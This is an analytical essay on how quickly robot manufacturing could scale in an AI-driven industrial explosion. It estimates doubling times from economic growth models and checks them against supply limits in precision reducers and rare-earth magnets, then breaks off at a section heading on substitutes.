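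The historical cases all relied on human workers. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, gives two rough estimates of how fast robots could multiply if they did the work themselves. Both estimates assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to direct it.

Davidson and Hadshar's first method estimates how long factories take to produce their own value in new equipment. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital they used, so replacing that capital would take about two years. Labour makes up about half of the costs, which lengthens the time, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh that. Better management by AI could shorten the time by a factor of two to four. They estimate a final doubling time of about a year or less.

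The second method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot takes to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. That estimate is too optimistic, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the number of factories has to double too, and the robots' earnings must cover the cost of the new factories almost at once. Building factories quickly also costs more. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour for design and management brings it back to about one year.

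Davidson and Hadshar rightly trust the second method less than the first. The payback time depends heavily on the assumed price of a robot. Binder's $30,000 robot, for example, pays for itself in six weeks. It also depends on human wages, which would probably fall as robots multiplied. A short payback time is good evidence that firms would want to build robots as fast as they could, but much weaker evidence of how fast that would be.

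Part 1 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) takes a more detailed approach, using the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In an economy whose only product is machines, 100 machines might make 110 more in a year. The economy uses 20 of these as parts and 10 to replace machines that have worn out. The remaining 80 are new capacity, so the growth rate is 0.8 a year.

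A real economy makes thousands of products, and extra steel is no help if it runs out of motors. The calculation therefore looks for a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate while supplying one another. In symbols:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and Kx is the total capital they need. The growth rate g multiplies Kx because an economy that grows by a fraction g must expand its capital by the same fraction. The von Neumann rate is the value of g for which the equation holds with every industry's output above zero.

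Binder solved this for 398 American industries, using government data on what each one buys and owns, and replaced human workers with robots and computers at estimated prices. The central result is a continuous growth rate of 0.788 a year, which means output grows 2.2-fold in a year and doubles in ten and a half months. This assumes that plants run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, that new factories are ready immediately, and that nobody consumes anything beyond what production requires. The table adds the omitted factors one at a time, with doubling times in months in brackets.

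| Cost added | Plants run as they do now | Around the clock, with normal stops | Around the clock, no stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 (14) | 0.85 (10) | 1.38 (6) |
| Robots and computers | 0.56 (15) | 0.79 (11) | 1.26 (7) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (16) | 0.70 (12) | 1.20 (7) |
| Construction delays | 0.45 (18) | 0.59 (14) | 0.95 (9) |
| Consumption | 0.23 (36) | 0.32 (26) | 0.57 (15) |

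Consumption makes the largest difference and is the hardest to predict, because it depends on what people and governments choose. The last row uses a standard economic model of saving. In a simpler case, where the economy reinvests half its output, Binder gets a doubling time of 20 months. Rivalry could push reinvestment higher. If two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the production of the second after two years.

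The physical estimates therefore support a doubling time of about 12 months if owners reinvest almost everything, and 24 months if they consume a lot. Agreement with Davidson and Hadshar adds only modest evidence, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first of their methods.

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster growth could be if firms changed their methods to suit cheap robot labour. They could do without offices and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. They could also return to older methods that use more workers and less machinery. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more people than a modern one, but less capital per tonne of steel. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling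 every four to eight months. Several of these effects are uncertain, and the estimate leaves out consumption.

Construction delays make it hard to go much faster. Binder illustrates this with an economy that has a single product. If capital makes r times its own value in new capital each year, and the new capital takes τ years to become useful, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = r × e^(−gτ)

With a half-year delay, the growth rate is 0.59 when r is 0.8 and 1.13 when r is 2. The delay cuts the growth rate by about a quarter in the slower economy and by more than two fifths in the faster one.

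By the same formula, to double every three months, capital would have to produce 5.5 times its own value each year, about seven times Binder's central figure. This assumes that factories take six months to build and that firms spend gradually during construction, so the average delay between spending and production is about three months. A small robot sector might reach that rate for a while by buying machines and parts from the rest of the economy, but an entire economy could not without much better technology.

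### The slower start from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, and today's mix is very different. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent in the United States now. Construction makes up almost 20 percent, compared with 5 percent.

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from one mix to the other without letting anyone's consumption fall. Binder uses energy production to measure the economy's size, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to build. If plants run around the clock, half of output is invested and new capital takes half a year to become useful, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. With 30 percent invested and a delay of one year, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

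Robot production grows much faster than this at first. In Binder's model with plants running around the clock and no construction delays, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years. To build that many, manufacturers would have to double their output roughly every five months, starting from 2026 production. The number of robots then doubles about once a year, reaching hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Robots can multiply quickly while they are a tiny part of the economy because their makers can draw on existing factories and suppliers. Growth slows once it requires more power plants, mines and steel mills. The robot sector might therefore use up much of the parts supply available to it while still growing at the faster pace.

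These models all assume that machines can do every job production needs, and some economists doubt that this will happen soon. Jones and Tonetti argue that automation speeds up growth only slowly because of "weak links", tasks that people still do and other tasks can't replace. The slowest necessary task limits output, however fast the machines become. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could take over the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then AI would probably have taken over the last tasks.

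Binder's reply works only if people can retrain and move quickly enough. Cotra and Lee's disagreement about the chip industry suggests that the last tasks left to people could be ones that few know how to do. But weak links are less of an obstacle to early growth in robot production than to growth in the whole economy. Humanoid production could double ten times from its 2026 level and still be smaller than car production is today, and people could do the tasks that robots couldn't.

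### If the doubling time keeps shrinking

So far the doubling time has been constant or has lengthened as the sector grows. It could also shorten, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If robots and factories cost half as much to make, the same capital can produce twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable figures for robots, so they looked at how many times production had to double in other sectors before the cost halved. It took about three doublings for the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy. Computer chips, a well-known exception, took only a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take between one and five doublings. Todd assumes that each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, as it did for solar panels, which means that costs halve after about three.

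If a robot sector takes a year to double at first, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings in size, successive sets of three doublings take 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 years. Those twelve doublings take about 5.6 years in total, compared with 12 years at a constant growth rate, though the total depends on the learning rate.

| Doublings completed | Constant growth rate | Growth rate doubles after every 5 doublings | After every 3 | After every 1 |
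|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years | 1.8 years |
| 6 | 6 years | 5.5 years | 4.5 years | 2 years |
| 9 | 9 years | 7 years | 5.3 years | 2 years |
| 12 | 12 years | 8 years | 5.6 years | 2 years |

These times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. The twelve doublings in the middle case take 2.8 years if the first takes 6 months, and just over 11 years if it takes 24 months.

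Taken literally, the middle case reaches infinitely many doublings after six years, which is impossible. Construction delays would slow the acceleration well before then. If new capital always takes three months to become useful, the twelve doublings take 6.4 years instead of 5.6 under Binder's formula, and the doubling time at the end is almost three months instead of six weeks.

The acceleration might also start late, because costs have to fall for mines, power plants and machine tools as well as for robots, and a small robot sector adds little to the world's experience of building those. Even if the acceleration started at once, it would hardly change when the scarcest inputs reach saturation. Suppose the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. An input with room for five doublings would then reach saturation after 4 years, compared with 5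 at a constant growth rate. An input with room for fifteen would reach it after 5.8 years, compared with 15.

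## Precision gears, screws and sensors

Makers of humanoid robots would probably run short of precision reducers before any other mechanical part. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world now makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, which is five doublings above the number built in 2025. Torque sensors, accurate encoders and roller screws would run short within two more doublings.

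### How the parts work

A reducer's ratio is the number of turns the motor makes for each turn of the joint. With a ratio of 100, the joint turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed and, ignoring friction, with a hundred times its torque.

In a strain wave reducer, an oval cam presses the teeth of a flexible ring into those of a rigid ring at two opposite points, which move around the ring as the cam turns. The flexible ring usually has two fewer teeth, so each turn of the cam moves it back by two teeth. If it has 200 teeth, the motor must turn the cam 100 times to turn the joint once. *Actuators in Robotics and Automation Systems* (Yee and Ang, 2018) gives ratios of 64 to 320 for units on sale. The flexible ring is the hard part to make because it must bend twice with every turn of the motor without cracking.

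The disc in a cycloidal reducer typically has one fewer lobe than the surrounding ring has pins. Each turn of the input shaft rotates the disc by one lobe, so a disc with 40 lobes gives a reduction ratio of 40. The RV reducers in many industrial robots put a planetary gear stage before the cycloidal stage.

A single planetary stage has a much lower ratio, only 5 with 20 teeth on the central gear and 80 on the outer ring. Engineers can stack several stages, but each adds some backlash, the play between teeth that lets a joint wobble. *On the potential of high ratio planetary gearboxes for next generation robots* reports that backlash led robot makers to replace the planetary gearboxes in early industrial robots, and that cycloidal reducers are now in over 75 percent of industrial robots' joints and strain wave reducers in about 20 percent.

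A planetary roller screw carries heavy loads because its rollers touch the shaft along many threads at once. The manufacturer has to grind matching threads on the shaft, the nut and every roller. A torque sensor is a piece of metal that flexes slightly under load, with thin strips attached whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch. An encoder reads marks or magnetic poles on a ring that turns with the joint. The encoder has to be very accurate, because an error of a tenth of a degree at the hip moves a foot 90 centimetres away by about 1.6 millimetres.

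### Why factories make so few

These parts have never had a mass market. Their main buyers make industrial robots and machine tools, and production of robotic arms has been doubling only about every eight years. Denain and Rivière put world output at about 3 million precision planetary gearboxes, 2 million cycloidal reducers and 12 million strain wave gears a year, compared with 7 billion cameras. According to Michael's *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics*, nearly all robot companies used to buy their precision reducers from just two Japanese firms, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco. Newer suppliers are still small. Han's Motion, a Chinese firm that the newsletter thebodyproblem calls an emerging player, made just over 80,000 strain wave gears in 2023, enough for fewer than 7,000 humanoids.

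Robot designs also differ too much for suppliers to make one standard part in bulk. *Physical AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives thin profit margins and an immature supply chain as further reasons. Force sensors also lack a large market outside robotics.

### Five doublings

Denain and Rivière's ceilings assume that a typical humanoid has 6 planetary and 4 cycloidal reducers, so 3 million planetary reducers are enough for 500,000 robots, as are 2 million cycloidal ones. Their figures for strain wave gears imply 12 per robot. The table adds the time to saturation if output of the parts stays constant, starting from production of 16,000 robots in mid-2025.

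| Part | Humanoids a year that world output could supply | Doublings | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 5.0 | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 9.9 years |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 6.0 | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 11.9 years |
| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 6.3 | 1.6 years | 3.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
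| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 6.6 | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.1 years |
| Ball screws, lead screws | 2,500,000 | 7.3 | 1.8 years | 3.6 years | 7.3 years | 14.6 years |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7.9 | 2.0 years | 3.9 years | 7.9 years | 15.7 years |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 8.2 | 2.0 years | 4.1 years | 8.2 years | 16.3 years |

Humanoid production could grow 31-fold from its 2025 level before it used up world output of reducers. That would happen in autumn 2026 if production doubled every three months, at the end of 2027 if it doubled every six months, in mid-2030 if it doubled every year, and in mid-2035 if it doubled every two years. The first date is already ruled out, because production did not double every three months. If manufacturers build about 54,000 humanoids in 2026, a little over three doublings remain. Counting from mid-2026, humanoids would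 then use up world output in spring 2027, early 2028, autumn 2029 or late 2032 at the same four growth rates.

The estimates behind these dates are rough. CSET's *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics* says demand for robot parts is nearly impossible to estimate, because there is no standard parts list and private companies rarely publish figures. Denain and Rivière think their output figures for screws, sensors and servo motors are probably too low.

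The estimate of 12 million strain wave gears a year worldwide may be too high. Harmonic Drive, the world's largest maker, says its Japanese plants can make 220,000 a month, or 2.6 million a year. Michael reports that the company runs its plants at half capacity, which would mean about 1.3 million gears. Humanoid.guide (2026), a trade publication, puts Harmonic Drive's market share at 50 percent. World output would then be about 2.6 million gears, enough for 220,000 humanoids a year. Actual output is probably higher, because the company also has plants abroad, and if its gears cost more than its rivals', its share of units is smaller than its share of sales. Still, strain wave gears could well run short before the other two types.

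Most of these parts also have buyers already. If the 542,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2024 had six joints each, and three quarters of those joints had cycloidal reducers, the robots needed 2.4 million of them, more than Denain and Rivière's estimate of world output. Unless suppliers made more, humanoid makers could hardly buy cycloidal reducers in large numbers without taking them from makers of factory robots.

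### If reducer output grows too

Denain and Rivière estimate that reducer output will grow at least fourfold by 2030, which is consistent with suppliers' current expansion plans and means doubling about every two years. If demand suddenly jumped, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. The table assumes that this larger increase would take four years and that both growth rates would then continue.

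| Growth in reducer output | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 9.9 years |
| Doubling every 2 years | 1.4 years | 3.3 years | 9.9 years | Never |
| 10-fold in 4 years | 1.6 years | 4.2 years | 29 years | Never |
| 30-fold in 4 years | 1.8 years | 6.4 years | Never | Never |

If reducer output doubles every two years and robot production doubles every year, robots' share of reducer output doubles every two years. Robots then take twice as long to use up the supply as they would if reducer output stayed constant, and by that point manufacturers are building nearly 16 million humanoids a year instead of 500,000. If robot production doubles every three months, however, even a 30-fold increase in reducer supply delays that point by only about six months.

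Doubling every two years seems achievable. In 2022 Harmonic Drive planned to spend about $70 million to raise its Japanese capacity from 150,000 to 220,000 gears a month between March and August. That is a 47 percent increase in half a year, although the main building already existed. The faster rates would require the whole industry to expand at roughly that pace for years.

### Hands

Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has fairly simple hands, and dexterous ones would need many more reducers. The investment newsletter humanoidalpha, in *Harmonic Drive Systems*, reports that the company counts about 12 axes that could use its gears in two arms, at least 8 in the legs and about 15 in each five-fingered hand. Adding two such hands raises the total from about 20 to about 50. Tesla's Optimus has also gained hand motors. A 2024 source cited by the Jamestown Foundation listed 12 small motors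 in each hand, far fewer than the newest version has.

Denain and Rivière think the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if enough of the industry adopted hands like the newest Optimus's. Tripling the number of every type of reducer would lower the ceiling from 500,000 humanoids a year to about 167,000. Saturation would come 1.6 doublings earlier, which is about five months if production doubles every 3 months and a little over three years if it doubles every 24.

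Finger joints need small reducers, though, so the increase would not be spread evenly. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of them instead of 12, and annual output, by Denain and Rivière's figure, would be enough for about 214,000 humanoids. The number could be even lower, because finger gears are much smaller than those in other joints and existing plants may be unable to make enough of them.

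But many robots may not need such hands. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and that the AI company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. This is a good reason not to apply the tripled figure to the first million robots. The argument is weaker for robots that have to build other robots, because that work still includes connecting cables and fitting small parts.

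### Do reducers hold back Western robot makers?

Alden says precision reducers are not a bottleneck in the Western robotics supply chain. The claim is based on *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026), which Alden wrote with Amelia Michael for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. They found that robot makers can usually buy the main components from suppliers in the United States, Japan, Europe or other allied countries, although Chinese components are much cheaper and their makers are expanding quickly.

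This conflicts with Denain and Rivière's conclusion less than it seems to, because the two studies asked different questions. Michael and Alden studied industrial robots, which manufacturers build in fairly stable numbers, and asked whether firms could obtain parts without China. Denain and Rivière asked how many humanoids the whole world could build if demand became almost unlimited. Parts that are easy to buy today could still run out after robot production doubles a few times.

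If Harmonic Drive's Japanese plants are half idle, they could make another 1.3 million gears a year, enough for about 110,000 humanoids with 12 gears each. That is twice the likely production of humanoids in 2026, so a Western firm has little reason to worry about supply now. But humanoid production would use up this spare capacity after doubling once or twice, and sooner if the robots had dexterous hands. Western designs are more exposed to a gear shortage because they tend to rely on high-ratio gears, while many Chinese designs use larger magnets instead.

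Michael and Alden's claim about dependence on China is well supported. Humanoid.guide puts Chinese firms' share of the market for strain wave gears at 42 percent, and the share of Japan's Nabtesco in the market for RV reducers at 65 percent. A buyer who lost access to every Chinese strain wave gear would lose less than one doubling of supply, compared with about four for magnets. Capacity for encoders and position sensors is similarly spread out, with McKinsey putting China's share at 40 percent, Japan's at 30 percent and Germany's at 15 percent. Humanoid.guide puts the Chinese cost advantage in precision motion parts at 30 to 70 percent, but a robot that could replace a worker would probably be worth building with the more expensive parts.

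A reducer still has to be built into an actuator, and *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026) states that nobody in the United States produces the actuators that move humanoids. That may be too sweeping, since Humanoid.guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence* cites a Forbes report that 1X makes its own motors in California. Either way, American capacity is small, and *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* notes that the effort to move drone production to the United States began in 2020 and is still incomplete.

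### Why gears are a softer limit than metal

Making more reducers takes new factories but no new mines. The gears have to be accurate to within micrometres, but they don't need the nanometre precision or clean rooms of a chip plant. Based on Harmonic Drive's 2022 expansion, the equipment to make one more gear a year costs about $83. Making twelve gears for each of 10 million humanoids a year would take about $10 billion of equipment. Buildings would add to that, but buyers would spend about $135 billion a year on the robots even at $13,500 each, the price *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* gives for the G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree.

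The gear industry has already been through one shortage. In 2017, The Robot Report wrote that Harmonic Drive had to extend its delivery times as robot makers ordered more gears. The company then expanded, and now has half-idle plants. A copper shortage would be harder to end by expanding production. The cycle of shortage and overcapacity could also make gear makers reluctant to build ahead of the next boom, so robot companies might have to pay for the new plants themselves or sign long contracts.

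Engineers can also replace one type of reducer with another, though the substitute may be bulkier or less accurate. If all 17 million reducers were interchangeable, they would be enough for about 770,000 humanoids a year at 22 each, instead of 500,000. *On the Potential of High-Ratio Planetary Gearboxes for Next-Generation Robotics* (Varadharajan, Lopez Garcia and colleagues, 2023) discusses robot makers that build their own planetary gearboxes, which would bring in firms outside the specialist industry. Michael notes that AI can compensate for less precise hardware in collaborative robots, the smaller machines that work beside people, so some robots could use gears that today's buyers would reject.

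The limit would be tightest in the first year or two of very fast growth, because new gear plants need scarce grinding machines and workers who know how to use them. A gear maker might take about a year to order machines and get a new plant working properly. If robot production doubled every three months, it would grow 16-fold in that time.

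## Rare-earth magnets

The world makes enough NdFeB magnets for more than 80 million humanoids a year, about 160 times as many as Denain and Rivière's figures for reducers allow. Humanoid production could double twelve times from its 2025 level before it used up the rare earths in these magnets. But other robots already contain several hundred times as much magnet material as humanoids do, and China makes more than 90% of the strongest magnets. The room for growth therefore depends heavily on which robots and suppliers the calculation includes.

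### What the magnets do

A joint motor turns because the magnetic field of its coils pushes against the field of the magnets on its rotor. With weaker magnets, the motor has to be larger or its coils need more current to produce the same torque. Extra current heats the coils, and the heat rises with the square of the current. When a robot stands with bent knees, its knee motors heat up continuously because they must produce torque even though nothing moves.

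Heat can also permanently weaken the magnets. As an NdFeB magnet warms up, the field of the coils can more easily reverse the magnetisation of small regions inside it. The heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium make this reversal harder. They replace some of the neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr), so the magnet tolerates more heat but is slightly weaker. One kilogram of terbium has the same effect as 2.5 kilograms of dysprosium, and Alden uses this ratio to express both as "dysprosium-equivalent".

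According to the IEA's *Rare earth elements*, light rare earths come mostly from hard-rock mines, such as Bayan Obo in China and Mount Weld in Australia. Clays in southern China and Myanmar are richer in heavy rare earths, and Myanmar mined over 40 percent of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024. Every rare-earth mine produces a mixture, so miners can't raise output of one element alone when its price goes up. The clays also contain plenty of NdPr, but the hard-rock mines yield only traces of dysprosium.

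### From kilograms of magnet to grams of dysprosium

Alden starts from published estimates of 2 to 4.5 kg of magnet per humanoid. Robots with high gear ratios are near the bottom of this range, and those with large, lightly geared motors are near the top. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives 2 to 4 kg for a robot with more than 40 motors. Shanghai Metals Market's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* (2026) uses 2.55 kg for humanoids and other high-end service robots. The agreement gives the range some support, though market analysts may be relying on the same few sources.

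The next step is to estimate the magnet's grade, which indicates how much heat it can withstand. Robot makers don't disclose the grade, so Alden infers it from a line of robot-joint motors whose coils can reach 155°C. Magnets stay cooler than the coils, so Alden assumes an even split between H-grade magnets, which withstand 120°C, and SH-grade, which withstand 150°C.

The last step is to estimate how much of each rare earth a kilogram of magnet contains. A 2022 report by the US Department of Energy lists 272 g of NdPr and 28 g of dysprosium per kilogram of H-grade magnet, and 258 g and 42 g for SH-grade. Manufacturers can now use less dysprosium by concentrating it at the boundaries between the magnet's crystal grains (grain-boundary diffusion). Alden therefore halves the dysprosium in each grade and replaces it with an equal weight of NdPr. The average of the two grades is then 282.5 g of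 NdPr and 17.5 g of dysprosium per kilogram.

World sales in 2024 were about 87,000 tonnes of NdPr and 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium-equivalent (2,700 tonnes of dysprosium plus 2.5 times 800 tonnes of terbium). Dividing each total by the amount used in one robot gives the saturation output for that material.

| | 2 kg of magnet | 3.25 kg (midpoint) | 4.5 kg of magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NdPr per robot | 0.57 kg | 0.92 kg | 1.3 kg |
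| Dysprosium per robot | 35 g | 57 g | 79 g |
| Robots a year from world NdPr | 154 million | 95 million | 68 million |
| Robots a year from world dysprosium-equivalent | 134 million | 82 million | 60 million |

The two limits are close together because robots would use light and heavy rare earths in nearly the same ratio as the world supplies them. A robot contains 16 times as much NdPr as dysprosium, and the ratio in world supply is about 18 to 1.

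The magnet grade is the least certain assumption. Alden estimates that moving up or down one grade would change the dysprosium content by up to 50 percent. The sector could reach the dysprosium limit 0.6 doublings earlier with a higher grade, at about 55 million robots a year, or a full doubling later with a lower one. The estimate also assumes that robot makers halve the dysprosium by using grain-boundary diffusion. The IEA says heavy rare earths make up 8.5 to 11 percent of the magnets in high-performance electric cars, exactly twice the range that Alden uses for cars. Without grain-boundary diffusion, the dysprosium limit is 41 million robots a year. Neither assumption makes much difference to NdPr.

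### Twelve doublings

For a robot with 3.25 kg of magnet, the times to saturation from mid-2025 are as follows.

| | Doublings | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium-equivalent | 12.3 | 3.1 years (2028) | 6.2 years (2031) | 12.3 years (2037) | 24.7 years (2050) |
| NdPr | 12.5 | 3.1 years (2028) | 6.3 years (2031) | 12.5 years (2038) | 25.1 years (2050) |

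If manufacturers build 54,000 humanoids in 2026, annual production could double 10.6 times before it used the world's entire dysprosium output. Counting from mid-2026, it would reach that limit in early 2029 if production doubled every three months, autumn 2031 if every six months, early 2037 if every year, or late 2047 if every two years. The Adamas Intelligence figures for ten billion robots implied a limit of about 54 million robots a year, which is less than one doubling below the limit used here.

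More recent supply figures barely change these dates. The IEA expects demand for the four magnet rare earths to grow by a third between 2024 and 2030, to more than 120,000 tonnes. This implies about 90,000 tonnes in 2024, the same as Alden's total, but the match is weak confirmation because Alden took the heavy rare-earth figures from the IEA. S&P Global's *NdPr Market Report* (2026), a more independent source, puts world consumption in 2025 at 108,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide, which contains about 93,000 tonnes of metal. Using that figure would delay saturation by only a tenth of a doubling time.

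The US Geological Survey doesn't publish world output of each rare-earth element. Johnston estimates that miners produced 380,000 tonnes of all rare-earth oxides in 2024. Alden's NdPr figure equals about 101,000 tonnes of oxide, or 27 percent of that total. But S&P Global estimates that 34 percent of NdPr supply is recycled, much of it from scrap from Chinese magnet factories. Without that, NdPr would be about 18 percent of mine output.

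Scrap creates more uncertainty than the differences between the official figures do. Cutting and grinding magnets produces a lot of it, which factories recover and reuse. If the 87,000 tonnes includes this material each time it goes through a factory, about a third less reaches finished magnets, and saturation comes 0.6 doublings earlier.

Supply will also grow. S&P Global expects NdPr demand to rise by about 6 percent a year until 2030. If supply matched this and kept growing at that rate, saturation would come less than a month later with robots doubling every 3 months, 14 months later with yearly doubling, and five years later with doubling every 24 months. *New rare earth supply falls short of rising global demand* cites a slightly faster forecast from Bloomberg Intelligence, in which growth outside China raises NdPr supply by 41 percent, or half a doubling, by 2030.

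### Adding the industrial robots

The 16,000 humanoids of 2025 contained about 52 tonnes of magnets. SMM estimates that industrial robots used 16,783 tonnes in the same year, more than 300 times as much, and that service robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, used another 1,706 tonnes. With Alden's magnet composition, the world's NdPr supply is enough for about 308,000 tonnes of magnets a year. Robots of all kinds use 6 percent of that, so their use could double only about four times before it reached the total, compared with about twelve and a half times for humanoids alone.

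SMM's figure may be too high. SMM assumes about 20 kg of magnet per industrial robot and uses China's official production count, which implies that China built about 755,000 robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière count only 570,000 robotic arms worldwide, which would have needed 11,400 tonnes at 20 kg each. S&P Global attributes about 4 percent of NdPr demand to robotics, equivalent to roughly 13,000 tonnes of magnets. That would leave 4.6 doublings, so the lower estimates add only about half a doubling.

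The choice of unit also matters. An industrial robot has about a sixth as many driven joints as a humanoid but, by SMM's estimate, about six times as much magnet material.

It would be wrong to apply a humanoid growth rate to all of this demand, though. SMM expects magnet use by industrial robots to grow 9 percent in 2026, a doubling every eight years. When one demand is small and fast and another is large and slow, each needs its own growth rate. Saturation comes when:

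h × 2^(t/T) + s × (1 + g)^t = S

Here h is the present demand from humanoids (52 tonnes), T is their doubling time, s is the demand from industrial robots (16,783 tonnes), g is its yearly growth rate (0.09) and S is world supply (308,000 tonnes). The equation has no closed-form solution, but a few rounds of estimation are enough. If humanoid production doubles every year, humanoids alone would use the whole supply after 12.5 years. By then industrial robots would need about 49,000 tonnes, leaving 259,000 for humanoids, who would need that much after 12.3 years. Repeating the calculation barely changes the answer.

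| | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids alone | 3.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.5 years | 25.1 years |
| Humanoids, plus industrial robots growing 9 percent a year | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 12.3 years | 23.5 years |
| Industrial robots' share of supply at saturation | 7 percent | 9 percent | 16 percent | 41 percent |
| All robots growing at the humanoid rate | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 4.1 years | 8.1 years |

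If humanoid production doubles every year, a slow-growing source of demand that is now 300 times larger than demand from humanoids brings saturation forward by only about three months. The shift depends on the share of supply that the slow-growing demand will take at saturation. If that share is f, saturation comes log₂(1/(1 − f)) doublings earlier, which is a quarter of a doubling for 16 percent.

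The last row of the table is much more worrying, and it would be the relevant one if a self-expanding industry relied mainly on robotic arms, as Binder expects. At 20 kg of magnets per arm, world supply would be enough for about 15 million arms a year, a little over four doublings above SMM's count for 2025. Magnet use per arm is falling, and lighter arms would need less, but the figure of twelve doublings holds only if most new robots are humanoids or other machines with small motors.

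### Supply outside China

The IEA puts demand for magnet rare earths outside China at about 40,000 tonnes a year. Mines outside China and Myanmar produce enough to cover 45 percent of it, refineries 20 percent, and magnet plants 14 percent. The table converts these figures into numbers of humanoid robots, assuming that a fifth of the 16,000 built in 2025 came from outside China and that only those robots draw on this supply.

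| Stage outside China and Myanmar | Robots a year | Doublings | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | 18 million | 12.5 | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 12.5 years | 25.0 years |
| Refineries | 8.2 million | 11.3 | 2.8 years | 5.7 years | 11.3 years | 22.6 years |
| Magnet plants | 5.7 million | 10.8 | 2.7 years | 5.4 years | 10.8 years | 21.6 years |

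Magnet plants outside China seem to make enough magnets for plenty of growth in robot production only because the calculation gives robot makers the plants' entire output. Other buyers outside China already want about seven times as many magnets as these plants make. If Chinese exports stopped and robot makers could get only a tenth of the remaining supply, they could build about 570,000 humanoids a year, a limit that annual output would reach after 7.5 doublings instead of 10.8.

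S&P Global expects refineries outside China to raise their output of NdPr oxide from 8,000 tonnes in 2025 to 12,000 in 2026, 27,000 in 2028 and 46,000 in 2030. Output would double every two years, so a robot sector that also doubled every two years would grow no faster than this supply. Companies have announced capacity of 64,000 tonnes for 2030, so the forecast already allows for late or underused plants. Higher prices also support the expansion. NdPr oxide rose from about $74 per kilogram in December 2025 to $120 in mid-2026, and S&P Global estimates that $75 to $80 would sustain more than 90 percent of current and possible output outside China. Still, rare-earth projects can take a long time. Nolans, an Australian mine and refinery that could meet about 4 percent of world NdPr demand, took almost two decades to approach a final investment decision.

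Magnet plants are expanding more slowly. The IEA estimates that existing and planned plants outside China will make magnets containing about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2035, roughly three times their present output. This would be enough for about 18 million humanoids a year, but existing buyers would need most of it.

Heavy rare earths are in very short supply outside China, but a humanoid needs so little dysprosium that one new plant could make a large difference. Alden describes output outside China's sphere of influence as negligible, and Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, found that no American company produced sustained commercial quantities in 2025, although at least five were building capacity. S&P Global reports that the Caremag plant in France, due to open in late 2026, will be able to make 500 tonnes of dysprosium oxide and 100 tonnes of terbium oxide a year. Together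 these are equivalent to about 650 tonnes of dysprosium metal, enough for 11 million humanoids, which is more than refineries outside China could now support with NdPr.

Car makers will want the same dysprosium, and magnet makers outside China may need more of it per robot if they can't use grain-boundary diffusion. According to the IEA, only one company outside China supplies equipment for this technique, at a cost reportedly more than ten times higher. Without the technique, the Caremag plant's output would be enough for fewer than 6 million humanoids.

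The price of dysprosium is a much smaller problem. At the 2025 average of $239 per kilogram of oxide, a humanoid contains about $16 worth. Dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, but paying the European price would add only about $60 to the cost of a robot. A Western robot maker therefore has more reason to worry about whether it can get the material than about the price.

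### What substitutes could gain

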